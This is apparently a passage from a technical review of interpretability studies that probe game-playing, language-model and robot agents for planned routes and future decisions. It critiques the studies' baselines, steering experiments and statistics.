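Some hand-built levels separate the decoded route from the board more clearly. The agent starts next to a box it can push straight onto a target at the entrance of a corridor, but doing so blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without extra time, but it needed two extra steps for ten-square corridors and three for fourteen-square ones.

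In five examples with the longest corridors, the probe first decodes the push that blocks the corridor, which is what the agent does without extra time. Over later ticks, the decoded path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the decoded plan changes, and the agent now pushes the first box out of the way and solves the level. The probe decodes two different plans for the same board, and each matches what the agent does if it starts moving at that point. A predictor given only the board could not produce both plans. Five chosen examples are a small sample, but researchers could score a large set of levels in the same way.

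Bush and colleagues also removed a wall during some episodes, which opened a shorter route for a box. In three of five examples the decoded plan switched to the new route, and in the other two it stayed on the old one. A probe that relied on features of the current board should have switched every time, so the two failures are evidence that the activations can still encode an earlier route.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes takes extra time unprompted by walking in a loop back to its starting point without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the loops in the first five steps of play.

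The box labels can't change during a loop, because no box moves. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score still rose by 0.96 percentage points per step in loops, compared with 0.60 at the same steps in other episodes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the score started at 51.1 per cent in loops and 68.1 per cent elsewhere, so it had more room to improve in loops. Matching the steps by score as well as by time would correct for this.

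High probe scores don't require recurrence, though. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, and their box probe reached an F1 of 84.5 per cent on it. Such a network always produces the same activations for the same board, so extra steps on an unchanged board can't improve what a probe decodes.

### Steering the agent with the probe's weights

To test whether the agent uses what the probes read, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector for a class to the activations at a square:

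h′ = h + w_k

Two tests each used 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 hand-built ones. In one, the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path. In the other, the agent can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, it always chooses the short one.

At every step, Bush and colleagues added the vector for NEVER to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent took it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five sets of vectors, with standard deviations for the random ones.

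| Layer | Agent route, probe | Agent route, random | Box route, probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors worked better than the random ones in every layer, but the random results for agent routes varied enormously. The five success rates averaged 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one was above two thirds, so some random vectors worked in most levels. The agent has only two routes to choose from and the edits disturb every square of the short one, so almost any disturbance might drive it to the other route.

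The box routes in layer 3 provide the clearest evidence, since random vectors almost never worked there. When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors, success rates fell much more for agent routes than for box routes, so the high success rates for agent routes depended heavily on keeping the agent off the short path. Adding a vector for the wrong direction would be a stricter control than adding a random vector, because it would come from the same trained probe.

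Bush and colleagues also used edits to make the agent play better, which a mere disturbance is unlikely to do. In 200 corridor levels that the agent never solves without extra time, they added the vector for either entering the corridor or pushing the first box aside. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

In layer 2, however, the box edit worked no better than random vectors, even though one-square probes decode the box label best from that layer. Other agents showed similar mismatches. In the ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained, edits worked very well in the first layer, but probes were more accurate in later layers. The layer where probes are most accurate may therefore not be the layer where the agent's choice is easiest to change.

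### Smaller effects on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent on Boxoban's hard levels, which remained after Guez and colleagues had filtered out those that trained DRC agents could solve. Their probes read one square but take in the activations of all three layers, 192 numbers in total. The two groups' interventions differ in several ways:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
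|---|---|---|
| Levels | Hand-built, with two routes | Hard Boxoban levels |
| Squares edited | The short route and the start of the long one | The current square of the box or agent |
| Edit | Adds a fixed vector | Raises one logit to a set level and sets the others to zero |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's action changes as intended |

Bush and colleagues scored their probes on ordinary Boxoban levels, though from the easiest set. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the probes were evaluated on simple toy levels, but Bush and colleagues used those for their interventions.

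The results for four of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes are below, in per cent. The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. For the best case, they tried the alternatives to the original direction and counted a success if any worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
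| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probes for the next box and the next target differ by 20 points in F1 but by less than one point in average effect. Ranking the four probes by accuracy would not have revealed the large gap in average effect between box direction and the other three.

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck. The higher scores don't do much to support this explanation. If each of three attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

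1 − (1 − p)³

For the average effects in the table, this gives 87, 20, 16 and 13 per cent, close to the best-case scores. Three attempts, each with the average chance of success, would give similar numbers even if the agent didn't avoid getting boxes stuck.

The F1 scores may also be inflated. Taufeeque and colleagues chose the probes' settings using a validation set of 20 per cent of the time steps, but don't say whether they kept episodes whole. If they didn't, the validation set may contain near-copies of training steps. The scores may also be slightly too high if they come from the same steps that were used to choose the settings. Any inflation is probably small, because probes with only 960 weights can't memorise many episodes. It wouldn't affect the intervention results, which are based on the agent's behaviour.

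The box probe could predict more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't compare this figure with the accuracy of a probe on the observation at the same distance. The comparison matters because some pushes are predictable long before they happen, for example when a box can leave a corridor in only one direction.

### Reading the route without a probe

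In their follow-up paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected each channel of the same network. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers found 20 channels that track the future moves of boxes, 10 that track those of the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 path channels. If a channel for "box right" is high at a square, a box on that square will probably go right.

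A researcher can read these channels directly, so a trained probe cannot have computed the route. Choosing labels by inspection allows wishful interpretation, but an automatic method supported the findings in four other networks.

Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the channels' activations from the current observation. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The difference is not just due to the number of channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. The recomputed activations still contain whatever the network can derive from the board in one step, so the agent relies on route information built up over several steps.

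The channels also help explain the weak effect of the agent probe. Directly editing the agent channels changed the agent's action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent at best for the probe. For boxes, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the probe results come from the earlier experiments on hard levels.

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes give weight to path channels and to channels that merely correlate with them. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 1 to each of two channels, only one of which affects the agent. The smallest edit that raises the logit by 2 adds 1 to each channel, so half of the change has no effect. If the probe used only the channel that affects the agent, the edit would add the full 2 there. Training does not favor that channel, since both help predict the label. Retraining the probes on the path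 channels alone would show how much of their accuracy depends on the others.

Even 53.2 per cent probably understates how much the agent uses its own planned path. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but they included steps when it was. The agent probe's 7.1 per cent average is therefore poor evidence of whether the network uses this information, as is its F1 of 72.3 per cent.

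The box labels are also incomplete when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. The label records only the next push, but the network also stores the later one in a separate long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel after the first box has passed. If a probe detects the later push before then, the scoring counts this as an error, although the agent does intend to make that push.

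## Language-model agents that choose moves

A language model that plays a grid game reads the position as text, with one symbol per square, and answers with the name of a move. Its activations at each symbol reflect only the text up to that point, so those for the top row contain nothing about the rows below. Researchers therefore usually probe at the end of the prompt, when the model has read the whole grid. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a probe applied after that reasoning can pick up moves the model has already written down.

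### When the plan is already in the text

Suppose the agent on the four-by-four grid writes that it will go up to a4 and then right to d4. A probe on the activations at the end of this reasoning might predict RIGHT at a4 very accurately, but a person could do the same by reading the text. The model processes its own words like any other input, so its activations can encode the written plan just as they encode the walls.

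The choice of when to probe is therefore part of the control. A probe can't rely on a written plan if it reads the activations before the agent writes its first word of reasoning. Once the reasoning has begun, researchers can train a baseline on the text so far and measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model that reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They warn that probes at the end of the reasoning can pick up information from the text, and that class imbalance can make a probe look better than it is, since speaking is correct at only about 13 per cent of their decision points.

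### A map and a route from GPT-OSS-20B

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on square grids with 7 to 15 squares per side. The grids ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. At each step the model received the whole current grid, reasoned, and output one move. It chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest.

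They recorded activations in layers 7, 15 and 23, at the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three before the answer. One probe received activations h together with the coordinates x and y of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time and a probe with 1,024 hidden units 75.7 per cent. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the linear probe had little chance of finding a map in any form. Its logit for class c is

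l_c = w_c · h + a_c x + b_c y

Changing the grid affects only the first term, which shifts the logit equally for every square. The probe therefore has almost no way to represent that the goal is on d4 in one grid and on a4 in another. A linear probe with separate weights for each square would be a fairer test.

The hidden-layer probe placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. Its overall accuracy fell from about 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent after it.

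Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, and they attribute many of these errors to a blurred internal map. However, two of the four moves are often optimal on open floor, so an arbitrary wrong move has a good chance of being optimal on a slightly shifted map. Of all the agent's moves, 82.5 per cent were optimal on the decoded map and about 87 per cent on the true grid, so the decoded map is probably an imperfect reading of the information in the model rather than the map the agent acts on.

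To decode routes, they trained small transformers with one, two or four layers on 3,000 runs and tested them on 300. The decoder predicted up to ten moves at once, and the labels were the moves the agent actually made. Prefix accuracy is the share of runs in which the first N predicted moves are all correct. The paper's text gives these scores, in per cent:

| Decoder | N | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Chance |
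|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 25 |
| Two layers | 1 | 41.5 | 66.5 | 25 |
| Two layers | 5 | 7.3 | Lower | 0.10 |
| Two layers | 6 | 5.0 | Lower | 0.02 |
| Two layers | 7 | 3.8 | Lower | 0.006 |

With the two-layer decoder, the activations after the reasoning gave better predictions for up to four moves, while those before it did better from five moves on. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model first holds broad spatial cues and a longer route, and that reasoning narrows its focus to the next move. The drop in map accuracy and the rise at N = 1 support the inference that the focus narrows. The evidence for a longer route is weaker because 7.3 per cent of 300 runs is only 22 runs and 3.8 per cent is only 11.

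The prompt contains only the current grid, so nothing the model wrote or computed at the first step carries over to the fifth. A fifth move decoded at the first step therefore can't be part of a stored plan that the agent later carries out. It is a prediction of what the model will choose when it is given the later grid. The model may still have looked ahead to that move when it chose its first.

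### Would the shortest route do as well?

Arghal and colleagues compare their decoders with random guessing, vary the decoders' size, and patch activations. None of these controls distinguishes a plan from the shortest route, which can be worked out from the grid.

A decoder that only repeats the next move can easily beat random guessing. If it reads that move correctly in 41.5 per cent of runs, and the agent keeps its heading with a probability of 0.65 at each step, the decoder's prefix accuracy is

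0.415 × 0.65^(N−1)

This gives 7.4, 4.8 and 3.1 per cent for five, six and seven moves, close to the reported 7.3, 5.0 and 3.8. The 0.65 is invented, but counting the turns in the recorded runs would give the real figure. The same rule would score 11.9 per cent at five moves after the reasoning, more than the actual decoder did. Either the agent turns more often than 0.65 implies, and the decoder before the reasoning had some information about later moves, or the decoder after the reasoning did not learn this simple rule.

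Arghal and colleagues reason that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, a larger one should do better, but the four-layer decoder did no better overall than the two-layer one. However, 3,000 runs may be too few to train the larger decoder well. The one-layer decoder also lost accuracy quickly on longer routes, as one would expect if the decoder has to compute them. A decoder could guess a short route such as "right, right, down" from even rough information about where the agent and the goal are.

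The patching experiments copied activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers at once did. Neither kind of all-layer patch isolates a representation of a route, because patching at the grid's symbols amounts to showing the model a different grid, and patching just before the answer copies an answer that is nearly complete.

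A current-state baseline that includes the shortest route would be a better control. Arghal and colleagues had already computed the optimal moves, so they could give these to the decoder and measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions beyond the optimal moves alone. They could also test only on grids with several equally short routes. One of their experiments used such grids, with a useless key on one of the two routes. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, so always guessing the key route would be right about two thirds of the time.

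The agent samples its words at random, so it can take different routes in two runs on the same grid, even though its activations before the reasoning are the same in both. A probe on those activations can at best predict the most common route. To predict the route in a particular run, researchers would have to probe partway through the reasoning, before the text reveals the route.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

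Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B before and after it reasoned on a fixed nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. They kept all occurrences of a state in the same part of the data split. Their probes also recovered less spatial information after the reasoning. The share of predictions within one square of the agent's true position fell from 95.5 to 60.8 per cent.

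Okcu and colleagues also trained a model that assigns each state a value based on the activations and predicts that the agent will move to the neighbouring state with the highest value. On a grid with four rooms, its accuracy was 45.4 per cent when the labels were the agent's own moves and 96.0 per cent when they were optimal moves. They take this to mean that the activations support the optimal ordering of moves better than they support the agent's actual choices. If so, a probe that seems to predict an agent's moves may be decoding the shortest route instead.

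But the high score may partly come from the method, because a square's value, once learned from one neighbour, also helps to predict moves from its other neighbours. Shortest-route labels always fit a single set of values, which an agent's sampled moves may not. A type-level control could test this by giving each state a random value and labelling each square with the move to its highest-valued neighbour. If the model also scored near 96 per cent on these labels, a score that high would not require a representation of the shortest route.

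To see when the agent settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues cut its reasoning at up to 80 points, asked for an immediate answer and read the probabilities of the four moves. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they used only cuts made before the agent first proposed a move in the text. This is a useful but incomplete control for leakage, because their rule for finding the first proposal ignores descriptions such as "to the left of the door", so the earlier text could still reveal the direction. The result also concerns only the next move.

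The written reasoning strongly affects what the agent does. When Okcu and colleagues paired a grid with reasoning from another decision, the agent gave the move that matched the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning, and gave its original move on that grid 0.13 to 0.17. Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as adding a random direction of equal length. Replacing all activations for the last twelve tokens of reasoning redirected the move in 20.8 per cent of cases. The agent may therefore really follow a plan decoded after the reasoning, but largely by reading its own text.

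### Detecting a behaviour or predicting it

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested whether probes predict a decision or only detect one the model has already written down. They used four reasoning models and six behaviours with two outcomes each, such as complying with a harmful request or refusing it. These behaviours aren't moves in a game, but they appear only in the model's final answer, so the probe's label describes a future event.

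They cut each response after every sentence and had the model complete it at least ten times from each cut. The label is the share of completions that show the behaviour. Repeated sampling suits agents that sample their moves, because a single run shows only one of the possible outcomes. For each model and behaviour, they trained a linear probe on responses to 100 prompts and tested it on responses to 100 others. The probe reads activations from one middle layer at the end of each sentence.

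The probes correctly predicted the more likely outcome in 64 to 91 per cent of cases, with accuracy above 70 per cent for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. They also estimated the probabilities better than random guesses or the dataset average did.

For comparison, Kortukov and colleagues trained the same kind of probe only on final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. This probe learns what they call detection features rather than prediction features. During the reasoning, it predicted the outcome much less accurately than the first probe. The gap narrowed in the last third and roughly disappeared in the answer. If the first probe had succeeded only by detecting a decision already in the text, the detection probe should have done about as well at the same points.

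Researchers could train one probe on text where a grid agent has just named RIGHT, and another on earlier reasoning that leads to RIGHT. If both predicted the move equally well partway through the reasoning, the second probe would probably be detecting a choice the agent had already written.

A weakness of this control is that final answers differ in style from reasoning, so the detection probe may fail partly because the text is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on the words of the reasoning so far wouldn't have this problem.

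A probe could also score well by recognising prompts that nearly always lead to the same outcome. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts led to both outcomes in ten samples. Where the figure was 23 per cent, an observer who knew each prompt's usual outcome would be right on the 77 per cent of prompts that led to only one outcome and at least half the time on the rest, or at least 88 per cent of the time overall. The dataset average is too weak a baseline to rule this out. Shuffling the labels among sentences from the same prompt would measure the effect, much as Mehrafarin and Konstas did among states at the same position.

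Kortukov and colleagues partly answer this objection with a steering experiment. The model generates ten candidates for each next sentence, and a probe with a hidden layer selects the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering raised the share of short-sighted choices about rewards from 46.2 per cent to 88.9 per cent in one direction and lowered it to 5.1 per cent in the other. All ten candidates follow the same prompt and earlier reasoning, so a probe that recognised only the prompt could not tell them apart. But the method selects text without changing the activations, so it doesn't show that the model uses the features the probe reads. A classifier given only the candidates' text might steer just as well.

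### Tool calls and robot arms

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probed two models that decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. Before the first token of reasoning, linear probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The models had not yet written a plan, but information in the prompt might explain the result. One benchmark mixes requests that suit the available tool with requests that don't, so a classifier could do well by comparing the request with the tool's description.

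They also added the average difference in activations between the two decisions while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions made with reasoning. Adding a direction of similar norm from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The first direction therefore affects the decision, but because the edit continued throughout the response, the experiment doesn't show that the model had reached its decision before it began to reason.

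In longer tasks, the delay since the last written plan also matters. Mehta and Datta found that an exchange about the plan affected their household agent's activations only about a quarter as much at the second action after it as at the first. Probe scores that pool several delays can hide such a drop.

Robot policies built on language models receive camera pictures and a written instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) examines runs in which the robot carried out a familiar task other than the one in the instruction. The researchers changed the instruction but kept the picture fixed, so the scene couldn't explain differences in the activations. These activations indicated which task the robot would carry out, and replacing them with those for another task redirected the arm. In the main experiment, the replacement also included the other task's picture, so the researchers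 ran a second experiment with the picture fixed.

Many vision-language-action policies output a chunk of several actions at once. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can read actions from these models' activations and that editing the activations changes the output. When a policy outputs chunks, the probe's label is the average over the chunk. Later actions in a chunk are part of the model's current output, so decoding them just before the model outputs the chunk is not evidence that it has planned beyond that chunk.

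*Chameleon* (2026) comes closer to a test for a plan. Its decoder predicts which object a robot arm will reach for later, at points where similar pictures require different actions. The baseline decodes the same label from stored observations, without the policy's working state, so it controls for memory of the past. But the researchers also used the future labels as training targets for the policy. The decoder's success therefore shows that the policy learned what they trained it to represent, but not whether such a representation would arise without that training.
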